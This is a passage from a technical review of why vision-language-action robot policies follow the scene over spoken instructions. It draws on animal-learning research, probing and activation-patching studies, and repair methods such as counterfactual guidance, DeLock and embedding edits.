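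| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The team should fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the results look good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

Many real-robot tests use ten trials per instruction. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials show only that the success rate is above 74%. A perfect score in 50 trials, the number used per task in LIBERO-PRO, shows only that the rate is above 94%. It takes 59 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 5%.

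Estimating the instruction effect takes more trials than estimating either rate alone because the effect is the difference between two uncertain rates. In the invented example with 100 episodes per instruction, the effect was 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 37 points. An interval of 10 points in either direction requires up to 193 episodes per instruction, though fewer are enough when both rates are close to 0 or 100%.

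These calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the situations in which people will use the policy. Fifty-nine successes with one pair of tasks in one scene are weak evidence about other scenes, since policies can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another. In the real-robot test by Guo and colleagues, for example, treating the 40 trials with new instructions as independent gives a 95% interval of 7% to 29% for the success rate, but the policy succeeded four times out of five with one instruction and never with six others. For a fixed total number of trials, testing many scenes and pairs of tasks a few times each is usually better than repeating one pair many times.

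## Telling an instruction never learned from one that is overruled

A swapped-instruction test can show that a policy does a scene's usual task regardless of the instruction. The policy may never have learned the instruction, or it may have learned it but still follow the scene, and the test can't distinguish between these two cases.

Psychologists have disagreed about the same question in animals. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the attention theories of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall, an animal learns little about a cue when a stronger one accompanies it. Other psychologists think the animal learns about both cues, but the stronger one keeps the animal from acting on what it learned about the weaker one.

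### Weakening the winning cue

One way to test this is to extinguish the dominant cue by presenting it without the outcome until the animal stops responding to it. If the animal learned little about the overshadowed cue, its response to that cue should stay weak. Kaufman and Bolles (1981) and Matzel, Schachtman and Miller (1985) found that the response grew stronger instead.

Matzel, Shuster and Miller (1987) got the clearest recovery in *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound*. They used thirsty rats, which drink more slowly when they expect a shock. The tone lasted ten seconds, and a light flashed during the last five.

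| Group | Eight training trials | Next four days | Fear of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | Tone and light, then shock | No tones | Weak |
| Tone extinguished | Tone and light, then shock | 48 tones without shock | Strong |
| Light only | Light, then shock | No tones | Strong |

The rats in the second group had no further trials with the light, but afterwards they feared it about as much as rats trained on the light alone. With only seven or eight rats per group, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The 1985 experiments, in which both cues started together, produced only a partial recovery. They also showed that the rats had to lose their fear of the overshadowing cue itself, since extinguishing another cue that had predicted the same shock did not help.

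Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) replicated the recovery and also found it in a less direct test. An animal can learn to fear a new cue that comes before a cue that already predicts shock. When the second cue had been overshadowed, animals learned to fear the new one only if the experimenters had first extinguished the overshadowing cue.

Two other results are harder to explain if the rats had learned little about the overshadowed cue. In *Reminder-induced recovery of associations to an overshadowed stimulus*, rats feared an overshadowed light more after seeing it again away from where they had been trained. In *Counterconditioning of an overshadowed cue attenuates overshadowing* (2000), experimenters paired an overshadowed cue with a signal for saccharin, which should have made the cue less frightening but instead weakened overshadowing.

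The evidence for recovery from blocking is weaker. *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (1999), the first report of it, found no recovery in the two-stage design after 200 trials of the blocking cue without shock, but did find it after 800. Blocking was easier to reverse when the two kinds of training trial came in a single phase. Boddez and colleagues describe an experiment in which extinguishing a blocking cue brought back the response to the blocked cue, but only in the context where extinction took place.

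Other experiments found no recovery. In seven experiments that gave rats rewards instead of shocks, extinguishing the winning cue either had no effect on the response to the losing cue or weakened it further. Pigeons that had learned to find a hidden target from two landmarks didn't recover from overshadowing either. Recovery happens under some conditions but not others, so its absence in one experiment doesn't show that the animal had learned nothing.

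### What recovery would show

The comparator hypothesis, which Miller and Schachtman proposed in 1985, explains recovery without any new learning about the losing cue. It assumes that an animal learns that both the tone and the light predict shock, and also that the two go together. When the light comes on at the test, the animal compares how strongly the light predicts shock with how strongly its companion does. A simple version is

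response to the light = L − C × T

where L is the association between light and shock, T the association between tone and shock, and C the association between light and tone. If L is 0.7 and the other two are 0.8, the response is only 0.06. Extinguishing the tone until T is 0.1 raises the response to 0.62, although L hasn't changed. The hypothesis can also account for the reminder result, because showing the light without the tone weakens C.

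This explanation implies that if extinguishing one cue strengthens the response to the other, training one cue further should weaken that response. But when Matzel and colleagues gave rats eight more pairings of the overshadowed light with shock, the rats feared the tone as much as before.

Backward blocking is such a decrease, and it occurs in people. Sanjuán and Nelson (2026), in *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure*, describe an experiment by Chapman in which people first saw two pairs of cues, AB and CD, each followed by an outcome. They then saw A with the outcome and C without it. Afterwards they rated B as a weaker predictor than D, although neither had appeared in the second stage. Psychologists call it retrospective revaluation when learning about one cue changes how someone responds to another cue that used to accompany it.

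To explain this, Van Hamme and Wasserman revised the Rescorla-Wagner rule so that it also updates an absent cue if a cue that is present brings it to mind. The absent cue changes in the opposite direction:

ΔV(absent) = −α′β(λ − ΣV)

Here α′ sets how fast an absent cue's strength changes, and ΣV covers only the cues that are present. In the earlier overshadowing example, the scene ended with a strength of 0.8 and the instruction with 0.2. If α′ is 0.1 and the scene then appears alone, without the outcome, until its strength reaches zero, the instruction's strength rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the blocking example, it rises from 0.01 to about 0.26.

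So recovery alone doesn't show that the animal had already learned about the losing cue, because under the revised rule the animal learns about that cue during the extinction trials. But the revised rule can't explain the reminder result, since it implies that a light shown without shock should lose strength.

| Account | Learning about the losing cue in training | After extinction of the winning cue | After more training of the winning cue |
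|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner rule | Little | No change | No change |
| Attention theories | Little | No change | No change |
| Comparator hypothesis | Substantial, but hidden at the test | Stronger response | Weaker response |
| Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule | Little | Stronger response, through new learning | Weaker response, through new learning |

A change in a cue's salience can also look like retrospective revaluation. In Sanjuán and Nelson's own experiments, training one cue made another that had previously appeared with it reduce people's responses. But people then learned about this second cue faster than about a control cue, so it had probably become more noticeable.

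An experimenter can freeze a policy's weights but can't stop a rat from learning during extinction, so in one respect this question is easier to answer for policies. If a frozen policy starts to follow an instruction when the scene changes, it must already have had some connection between the instruction and the movement.

### Removing the usual object

Take the earlier linear learner, with a scene cue s and an instruction cue l that are each +1 for left or −1 for right. Suppose the cues always agree in training, and the policy moves left when wₛs + wₗl is positive. Two sets of weights fit these data perfectly:

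| | Never learned the instruction | Learned it, but the scene overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene weight, instruction weight | 1.0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Output when the scene favors left and the instruction asks for right | 1.0 (left) | 0.6 (left) |
| Output for the same instruction without the scene cue | 0 (no preference) | −0.2 (right) |

Both policies fail a swapped-instruction test in the same way. They differ only when the scene cue is gone.

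Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on real policies. In the 15 LIBERO-CF tasks set in the Spatial scenes, they removed the object that each scene's usual task required and repeated the same swapped instructions. On average, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task |
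|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |

Lack of skill therefore can't explain all of the original failures. In many episodes, the policies could do the requested task but went for the usual object when it was there. In a separate test with both objects present, π0.5's grasps stayed mostly around the usual object when there was no instruction, but were spread around both objects when the instructions were swapped. This also suggests that the instruction had some influence.

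The removal test doesn't prove that the policy used the instruction to select the object. With one fewer object on the table, a policy may touch one of the others more often regardless of the request. To rule this out, a tester can remove the usual object, ask for each of two remaining objects in turn, and calculate the instruction effect between them.

Removing an object also changes the whole picture. In *Changes in Cue Configuration Reduce the Impact of Interfering Information* (Cubillas, Vadillo and Matute, 2017), people learned that a pair of colors meant a safe road and later that the same pair meant a mined one. When they saw only one of the two colors, their responses partly returned to the first meaning. Similarly, an altered scene could bring back behavior that a policy learned in pretraining, before it saw the ten tasks. The policy would still connect instructions to movements,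 but fine-tuning might not have contributed to that connection.

If removal doesn't help, the policy may still have learned the instruction, because the rest of the scene can trigger the usual movement by itself. This may have happened in the LIBERO-PRO experiment, when the arm reached for a missing bottle.

The comparison with extinction in rats is also loose, because removing an object from a robot's table is more like leaving out the tone than extinguishing the rats' response to it. Matzel and colleagues tested every group with the light alone, and the overshadowed rats still responded weakly. To strengthen that response, the experimenters had to undo what the rats had learned about the tone.

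### Finding the instruction inside the network

Another approach is to look for the instruction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns input into movement. Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that fact in a form that is easy to extract.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five VLAs several kinds of prompt, including the correct instruction, empty text and negated instructions. A probe on late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model, but the prompt often had little effect on behavior. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

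Grant and colleagues conclude that behavior is largely the same whatever the prompt, but this is true of only some policies and tasks. With an empty prompt in the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell only from 100% to 96%, while π0.5's fell from 91% to 32% and SmolVLA's from 89% to zero.

Jiang and colleagues probed for the specific object that the instruction named. They paired each of the ten Object scenes with requests for six objects and averaged the activations over the words of the instruction. The probe identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T, although both policies usually fetched a different one.

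Because the instruction is part of the input, a probe that reads "BBQ sauce" from activations at the words "BBQ sauce" may be recovering what the tester typed. Its success doesn't establish that these policies had learned the instruction and that the scene overruled it. In the example with two policies, suppose each network passes s and l along unchanged and applies the weights at the end. A probe can then read l with 100% accuracy from both networks, including the one in which l has a weight of zero.

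Probes on the base models, before fine-tuning, were just as accurate. This supports the objection, because the accuracy then can't be a sign of what the policies learned about LIBERO's tasks. Jiang and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that losing the target's identity completely is not why the policies fail.

Probing the action tokens would be more informative, because information about the instruction has to reach them from the text. Even if the probe finds that information, the later layers might not use it. A useful control is a policy trained with instructions shuffled among the demonstrations. If the probe does equally well on that policy, its accuracy is not evidence that the original network learned to use the instruction.

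### Following the instruction toward the movement

To see whether the instruction affects the movement, Jiang and colleagues used a layerwise action lens. Normally, a policy turns only its last hidden state into a movement. The lens applies the same final step to earlier layers, which shows roughly what movement the network would produce if it stopped there. For each layer, and for each step in which the policy refines random noise into a movement, they calculated

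D = (1/d) ‖â(new instruction) − â(original instruction)‖²

where â is the predicted movement and d averages the result over its values. The image was the same for both instructions, so any difference came from the text.

All four models tested responded to the changed instruction. Naming an absent object changed their predictions least, naming another visible object changed them more, and an unrelated sentence changed them most. The differences generally grew in the later refinement steps. This shows that the instruction affected how the models computed the movement, which a probe can't show.

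But D measures only the size of a change. If a new instruction shifts the predicted hand position by two centimeters, D is the same whether the hand moves toward the BBQ sauce or upward. An unrelated sentence doesn't specify any reachable object, so its large effect is probably a disturbance. A better measure would compare the shift with the difference between movements toward the two objects:

progress toward B = (â − a_A) · (a_B − a_A) / ‖a_B − a_A‖²

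where a_A and a_B are the correct movements from that position toward A and B. The result is 0 if the policy still heads for A and 1 if it heads for B.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to the movement. They multiplied every attention weight by the vector it applies to, added up the results for each input over all layers and heads, and compared the lengths of the totals.

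| Share of the contribution from instruction tokens | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | About 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T | 18.5–23.4% | About 12% | 13.5% |

An instruction with a small share can still have substantial control, because choosing between two bottles takes only one bit, while a robot needs visual information throughout a movement. On RoboTwin, the instruction supplied under 2% of π0.5's total, but replacing it with an unrelated sentence cut success from 73% to 49% in the standard setting. On LIBERO, the share varied little, but an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success to 12% on Goal and only to 65% on Object.

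Two further findings suggest where the problem might arise. In the tomato sauce example, the attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, so the network may have linked the right name to the wrong bottle. In the base version of π0.5, the activations at the instruction's words grouped mainly by the requested object, but after fine-tuning, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene.

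Jiang and colleagues split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation could be explained only by the scene and how much only by the requested object. From the second layer on, the scene's share rose and the object's share fell in all 12. This is consistent with fine-tuning having made scene information more prominent but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the change caused the failures. A robot that has to grasp things may need more scene information anyway.

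### Changing the activations

Activation patching provides causal evidence. A researcher runs the network once with the original instruction and once with a changed one, then repeats the second run but replaces the activations at one layer with those from the first. If this changes the predicted movement, the layer carries information about the instruction that affects it.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T, using 10,000 moments from LIBERO's Long suite. They changed the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions (such as "right" for "left"), naming absent objects, and deleting the text.

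GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and to empty text, but much less to synonyms or absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had nearly the same effect as using a synonym for the right one. Language had the most influence in GR00T's early layers, while in π0.5 its influence was split between the earliest layers and some later ones.

These results are good evidence that the instruction can influence the movement, but they don't show that it does so correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration. If the instruction changed from the left plate to the right one, a policy that correctly moved right would get a large error, and so would one that moved at random.

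Most of the analysis used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients instead of running the network again for each layer. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of full activation patching for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, so anyone studying π0.5 should use full activation patching.

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single predictions to whole episodes, a method they call activation injection. They recorded a policy's activations while it did task A in its usual scene. Then they put the policy in a different scene with the instruction for task B and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. For π0.5, they replaced the activations of all 50 action tokens in two late layers of the action expert. The table shows how often the resulting movements were closer to task A's than to task B's, excluding near ties.

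| Policy | Closer to the injected task | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

The rate for X-VLA is less impressive than it looks, because 60% of its steps were near ties. The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. The arm did the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size almost never made it do that task. When the researchers moved the object for the injected task 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

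The late layers of π0.5's action expert thus hold something close to a finished movement toward a fixed place. But the injected activations came from both the image and the instruction of task A, so the experiment doesn't show which of them determined the movement. It also doesn't show that the scene overruled the instruction in task B, because the injection overrode both task B's scene and its instruction.

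In a second, more direct test, Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 empty text, which cut its success on Goal from 90% to 6%. Injecting the activations that its vision-language model had produced with the correct instruction raised success to 80%. Changing the vision-language model's activations at the positions of the instruction restored the choice of task in four of the five VLAs, while random changes and changes for the wrong task did not. The changes had no effect on the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

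This is the best evidence in these studies that activations at the instruction's position can control what a robot does. It doesn't show what happens when the scene suggests a different task. To test that, one could give the robot a swapped instruction in an Object scene and replace the activations at the instruction's position with those from a scene where the requested task is the usual one. If the robot then went for the requested object, that would show the rest of the network can act on the right signal. The replacement activations should come from an early layer, because in later layers the activations at that position also contain information about the scene.

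### From test results to the kind of failure

No single test separates an instruction that the policy never learned from one that the scene overrules. The tests below start with the explanations that are easiest to rule out and keep the policy's weights frozen until the last step. A is the scene's usual task, and B and C are two other tasks possible there.

1. Check the text that the network actually receives. If it doesn't change with the request, as can happen with LIBERO-PRO, the software is at fault. A probe is useful here, because failure to find the new instruction even at the text tokens points to the same kind of problem.
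2. Ask for B in a scene where B is the usual task, to check that the policy has the skill.
3. Ask for B in A's scene and record where the gripper first closes. If it closes on B's object or just misses it, the policy has chosen correctly and any failure is one of movement. If it goes to where B's object stood in training, the policy has tied the instruction to a place. If it goes for A's object, continue.
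4. Remove A's object and ask for B and C in turn, over many trials. If the robot's choice follows the request, the policy has learned the instruction and A's object was overruling it.
5. If the choice doesn't follow the request, change the table, the camera angle and the layout, and ask for B and C again. If the choice now follows the request, the rest of the scene was overruling the instruction. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the policy may simply be failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
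6. Return to A's scene, ask for B, and patch in early activations at the instruction's position from a scene where the policy does B. If the robot goes for B's object, the later layers can act on the instruction, and the fault lies in how the policy processes the words in A's scene. If nothing changes, try other layers before drawing a conclusion.
7. Measure how fast the policy learns, the test that revealed some learning in Kamin's blocked rats. Fine-tune a copy of the policy on a few demonstrations that require the instruction, and do the same with a policy trained on the original data with blank instructions. If the copy learns clearly faster, its earlier training taught it something about the instruction. If it doesn't, and steps 4 to 6 also found no effect, the policy probably never learned to connect the instruction with a movement.

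## Restoring instruction following in a trained policy

If a policy has learned an instruction but acts on the scene instead, developers may be able to strengthen the instruction's influence without new training.

### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues propose a way to do this called counterfactual action guidance. The policy predicts its next movement twice from the same image, once with the instruction (a₁) and once without it (a₀). The robot then carries out

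a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

When ω is 1, this is the policy's ordinary movement. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the instruction makes.

Suppose a robot's hand is between the tomato sauce and the BBQ sauce, and a person asks for the BBQ sauce. The table gives the next movement in centimeters for three invented policies, with positive numbers toward the tomato sauce and negative numbers toward the BBQ sauce.

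| Effect of the instruction | Without it (a₀) | With it (a₁) | Guided, ω = 1.5 | Guided, ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Small | 4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, guidance reverses the hand's direction. In the last row, a₁ − a₀ is zero, so no value of ω changes the movement. Guidance can therefore help when the scene outweighs an instruction the policy has learned, but not when the policy never learned the instruction. It also amplifies errors in the difference between the two predictions, and Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the robot less accurate.

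They get a₀ either by giving the same policy a blank instruction, which is simpler and requires no training, or by training a separate vision-only policy. The table shows average success on LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of swapped instructions.

| Policy | Requested task, no guidance | With blank instruction | With vision-only policy | Usual task, no guidance | With vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
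| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 19.5% | 17.1% | 39.3% | 31.1% |

π0 gained less than one point. OpenVLA-OFT still almost never completed the requested task, although it got stronger guidance than the others (ω = 3 instead of 1.5). In the Object scenes, where its movements hardly depend on the text, it never completed a requested task with either kind of guidance.

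The vision-only policy still cut OpenVLA-OFT's success at the usual Object tasks from 98% to 57%, probably because two separately trained networks never predict exactly the same movement. Their predictions differ even when the instruction has no effect, and amplifying that difference disturbs the robot's movement. Measuring only how often the robot repeated its habit would have made this result look like progress.

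Image generators that use this kind of guidance usually get both predictions from one network that was trained with the text sometimes missing. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, its success rate on swapped instructions in the Spatial scenes fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. This result fits the earlier linear example, in which hiding only the instruction made the learner rely entirely on the scene.

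Guidance raised the time to compute each chunk of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. The separate vision-only policy doubled the memory needed, and training it for LIBERO took about three hours on eight GPUs.

On a real robot, Fang and colleagues compared guidance with collecting more data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and up to two of each alternative task. The table shows the combined results for four alternatives, with ten trials each.

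| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, the policy succeeded at only one of the four tasks, putting a cup on a plate, and guidance did not help with the other three. Adding a second demonstration helped about as much as adding guidance after the first, so a team that can still record data may find it easier to record another demonstration.

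### When guidance strengthens the wrong response

Guidance also amplifies instruction shortcuts, in which the arm goes to where the named object used to be. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested guidance with blank instructions on π0.5 after moving the alphabet soup and putting butter in its old place. The robot reached the soup in 21 of 50 episodes without guidance and in 5 with it, usually closing its gripper on the butter instead. Guidance also lowered success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

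They traced the problem to two routes from the instruction to the action tokens. One passes through the image tokens, which take in the object's name, and the other is direct. They blocked each route in turn in 200 episodes with moved objects. Blocking the image route reduced the number of episodes in which π0.5 reached the object from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached them in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict between the routes.

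Their alternative, pathway-separated guidance, treats the two routes differently. Let v be the change that π0.5 predicts at one step as it refines noise into a movement. The guided version is

v(guided) = v(direct route blocked) + 5[v − v(image route blocked)]

This method removes the direct effect of the instruction and amplifies the effect that passes through the image. When objects swapped places in the Object suite, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the ordinary tasks fell only to 95.2%. On three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, however, it did about as well as ordinary guidance (18.2% and 17.9%, compared with 12.3% with neither method), so its main advantage is with moved objects.

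It did not help π0.5 find the BBQ sauce. Attention from the words "BBQ sauce" was hardly stronger on that bottle than elsewhere in the image, so the route through the image had no reliable direction to amplify.

### Lock-in after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

Lock-in occurs when a policy stops responding to new instructions after fine-tuning on a small set of narrow demonstrations. *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied it on eight tasks, four simulated and four on a real robot. For each task, the researchers separately fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations that all had the same instruction.

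Their method, DeLock, has one part for training and one for use. During training, it penalizes changes to the vision encoder:

loss = imitation loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ stands for the encoder's current weights, θ₀ for its pretrained weights, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The encoder can still adapt, but the penalty discourages large changes. This is meant to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining about objects that are not in the demonstrations.

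When the robot is running, DeLock adds contrastive prompt guidance, which compares the new instruction with the one from training:

v(guided) = v(old) + w[v(new) − v(old)]

For example, a robot trained on "put right cup to box" may now be told "put left cup to box". The difference between its predictions for the two instructions comes only from the changed word.

Seven of the tasks tested a new instruction. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials for DeLock, for versions with one part removed, and for a version with guidance and a frozen encoder. The last column is for RETAIN, which blends the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones.

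| Trained on → asked for | DeLock | Penalty only | Guidance only | Frozen encoder | Blended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green mug → red or blue mug | 19 | 17 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Blue block on green → green on blue | 19 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Bread → apple or carrot | 17 | 15 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Lower microwave → upper | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Left plate → right plate | 13 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Right cup → left cup | 14 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
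| Door with banana label → apple label | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the eighth task, only the position of a moka pot changed. DeLock succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 4 without the penalty.

The penalty alone was nearly enough for new objects. For new places, the policy failed all 80 trials without guidance and succeeded in 51 with it. Guidance doesn't change the weights, so the policy must still have had some connection between the new instruction and the right movement.

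Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the changed word named an object or a location, but the demonstrations also differed. The mugs and food items stood in varied places, so the robot practiced reaching across the table, while in the other four tasks it always went to the same target. This lack of varied movements may matter more than the kind of word.

With only two possible targets, guidance might simply have pushed the robot away from the old one. To check this, Huang and colleagues replaced "right" with "write" in the new instruction. The robot went back to the left plate, as in training, which suggests that guidance depends on the meaning of the new instruction.

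DeLock succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials with each of the seven original instructions, so restoring flexibility barely reduced ordinary performance. But DeLock cannot repair a policy that a team has already fine-tuned without the penalty. Guidance alone succeeded in none of the 80 trials with new places, so the team would have to fine-tune the base model again with the penalty. The operator must also know which old instruction to contrast with the new one.

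Fine-tuning on a large dataset did not reliably prevent the problem. A version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings, put the left cup in the box in 11 of 20 trials when asked to, and the right cup in 8 of 20 when asked for that one. Choosing a cup at random would give similar results.

### Editing the vectors for individual words

Sometimes a policy follows its usual instructions but fails when a person words them differently. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes a version of π0.5 that could turn on a stove but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

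They asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to repair the policy by editing its weights. The model could inspect the weights, run calculations and request up to 50 batches of simulator tests, but it could not train the policy. In its best attempt, it changed 65 rows of the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token. It moved the vectors of unfamiliar words toward those of words in the usual instructions, such as "stove" or "wine":

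new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × target vector

The strength α ranged from 0.5 to 1. On the 335 test instructions that contained an edited token, success rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. The edit fixed 48 failures and caused four new ones. Results for the other 430 instructions did not change because the policy received the same vectors as before. Two other attempts also improved success, but by less.

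Moving the same 65 vectors by the same distances in random directions did not help, so the gain came from the choice of target words. A simpler program could probably achieve much of the same gain by replacing unfamiliar words before they reach the policy, but Zhang, Wang and Lin did not test this. Their edit applies wherever a token appears, so changing "fermented" to mean wine could cause errors in a kitchen that also stores pickles.

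The repair did not work for scene shortcuts. Three further attempts on LIBERO-PRO produced no edit that the language model kept. One discarded edit slightly raised overall success but had no significant effect on changed tasks and slightly lowered success with changed positions.

### Retraining with conflicting examples

Retraining on demonstrations that conflict with the scene's usual task can teach a policy new behavior, but the results depend heavily on how many tasks it has to learn. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, fine-tuned π0.5 on new tasks in existing LIBERO scenes:

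| Training data | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new tasks and 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| The same 5 new tasks and 40 originals | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new tasks | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same 16 new tasks and 40 originals | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% is weak evidence of instruction following because the policy could have replaced one default behavior with another while still ignoring the instruction. The five-task results are more informative. Hou and Zhao attribute the failures to dilution by the original data, but that may not fully explain them, since dilution didn't change how many conflicting examples the simple learner described earlier needed. In the third row, the new tasks made up about an eighth of the demonstrations, so the policy processed roughly 200,000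 examples of them over 200,000 steps and still almost always failed.

Training on the original tasks along with the 16 new ones prevented a drop in performance on the new tasks, but it did not make the policy better at following new instructions. Performance on the original tasks still fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

The choice of conflicting examples also matters. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) added mirrored scenes in which the same instruction required a different movement. They trained the policy on each original demonstration together with its mirrored counterpart. This raised π0.5's success rate from 36% with ordinary training to 59% when objects swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% when the task changed.

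The policy improved on the kinds of instruction change that the added data covered. When an instruction named a new destination in the Spatial scenes, the robot completed the old placement 3 times out of 30, down from 29. When the instruction named a new object, the robot still picked up the bowl, because every Spatial training instruction had involved the bowl. Training on more of the original demonstrations did not close the gap between ordinary and changed tasks.

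The policy must also be able to tell the added scenes apart. Chen and colleagues first mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A left-right mirror or an extra shift in position avoided this problem.

None of these experiments compares a policy with a confirmed scene shortcut to a fresh policy when both are trained on the same corrective data. They show what extra data can teach, but not how much an existing shortcut slows learning.

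### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, a 2022 paper on classifiers, offers an approach that requires less training. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them may still have learned what cows look like. Retraining only its last layer, on a small dataset where grass no longer predicts cows, could then make it rely on the animal. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this on medical data. Retraining the last layer could improve accuracy on the cases where the shortcut fails, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

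The method is less promising for robots, because the meaning of an instruction depends on the scene. A linear last layer has the same limit as the additive rule in the earlier two-sauce example. If earlier layers haven't already combined the name with the matching object in the image, reweighting their outputs can't do it. The late layers of π0.5 also hold something close to a finished movement, so earlier layers have probably already selected the object.

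### Critical learning periods

Some networks may not recover even after later training on good data. Kleinman and colleagues found that blurring one half of an image early in training could permanently reduce a network's use of that half. They also tested clear but mismatched inputs, with the two halves taken from different images early in training. After they trained the network normally, its units still tended to respond to one half or the other instead of combining them.

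The damage was greater when the task required both inputs. In one experiment, a network had to recognize an action from two frames of a video. When the frames came from unrelated videos during part of training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%. Early blurring did more damage to deeper networks.

Redundant instructions are a milder problem than either of these. The instructions are intact and correctly matched but unnecessary, and most VLAs have already learned to combine images with text in pretraining. DeLock's results also show that some of this ability can survive narrow fine-tuning. Retraining may therefore still work, though the possibility of permanent damage is a reason to test whether it has.

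Kleinman and colleagues largely prevented the damage by first training the network to fill in hidden parts of one frame using the other. The equivalent for a robot might be to predict missing words of the instruction from the image. But when the task can be inferred from the scene, the policy could predict the words from the layout alone, without linking them to the objects they name.

### Which failures developers can reverse

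The table gives the best results for each kind of failure. They come from different tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Failure | Repair | Success before → after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene overrules the instruction (π0.5) | Guidance with a vision-only policy | 13.2% → 21.7% | Extra training, double the memory, slower responses |
| Arm goes to an object's old place (π0.5) | Pathway-separated guidance | 16.6% → 40.8% | Extra computation; 1.5 points on ordinary tasks |
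| Lock-in to one object | Encoder penalty, with guidance in both cases | 18 of 60 → 55 of 60 | Fine-tuning again from the base model |
| Lock-in to one place | Guidance, with the penalty in both cases | 0 of 80 → 51 of 80 | The same, plus a known old instruction |
| Unfamiliar wording | 65 edited embedding rows | 74.3% → 87.5% | Simulator tests; four new failures in 335 instructions |
| Almost no response to the instruction (OpenVLA-OFT) | Guidance with a vision-only policy | 0.4% → 2.1% | Success at the usual tasks nearly halved |

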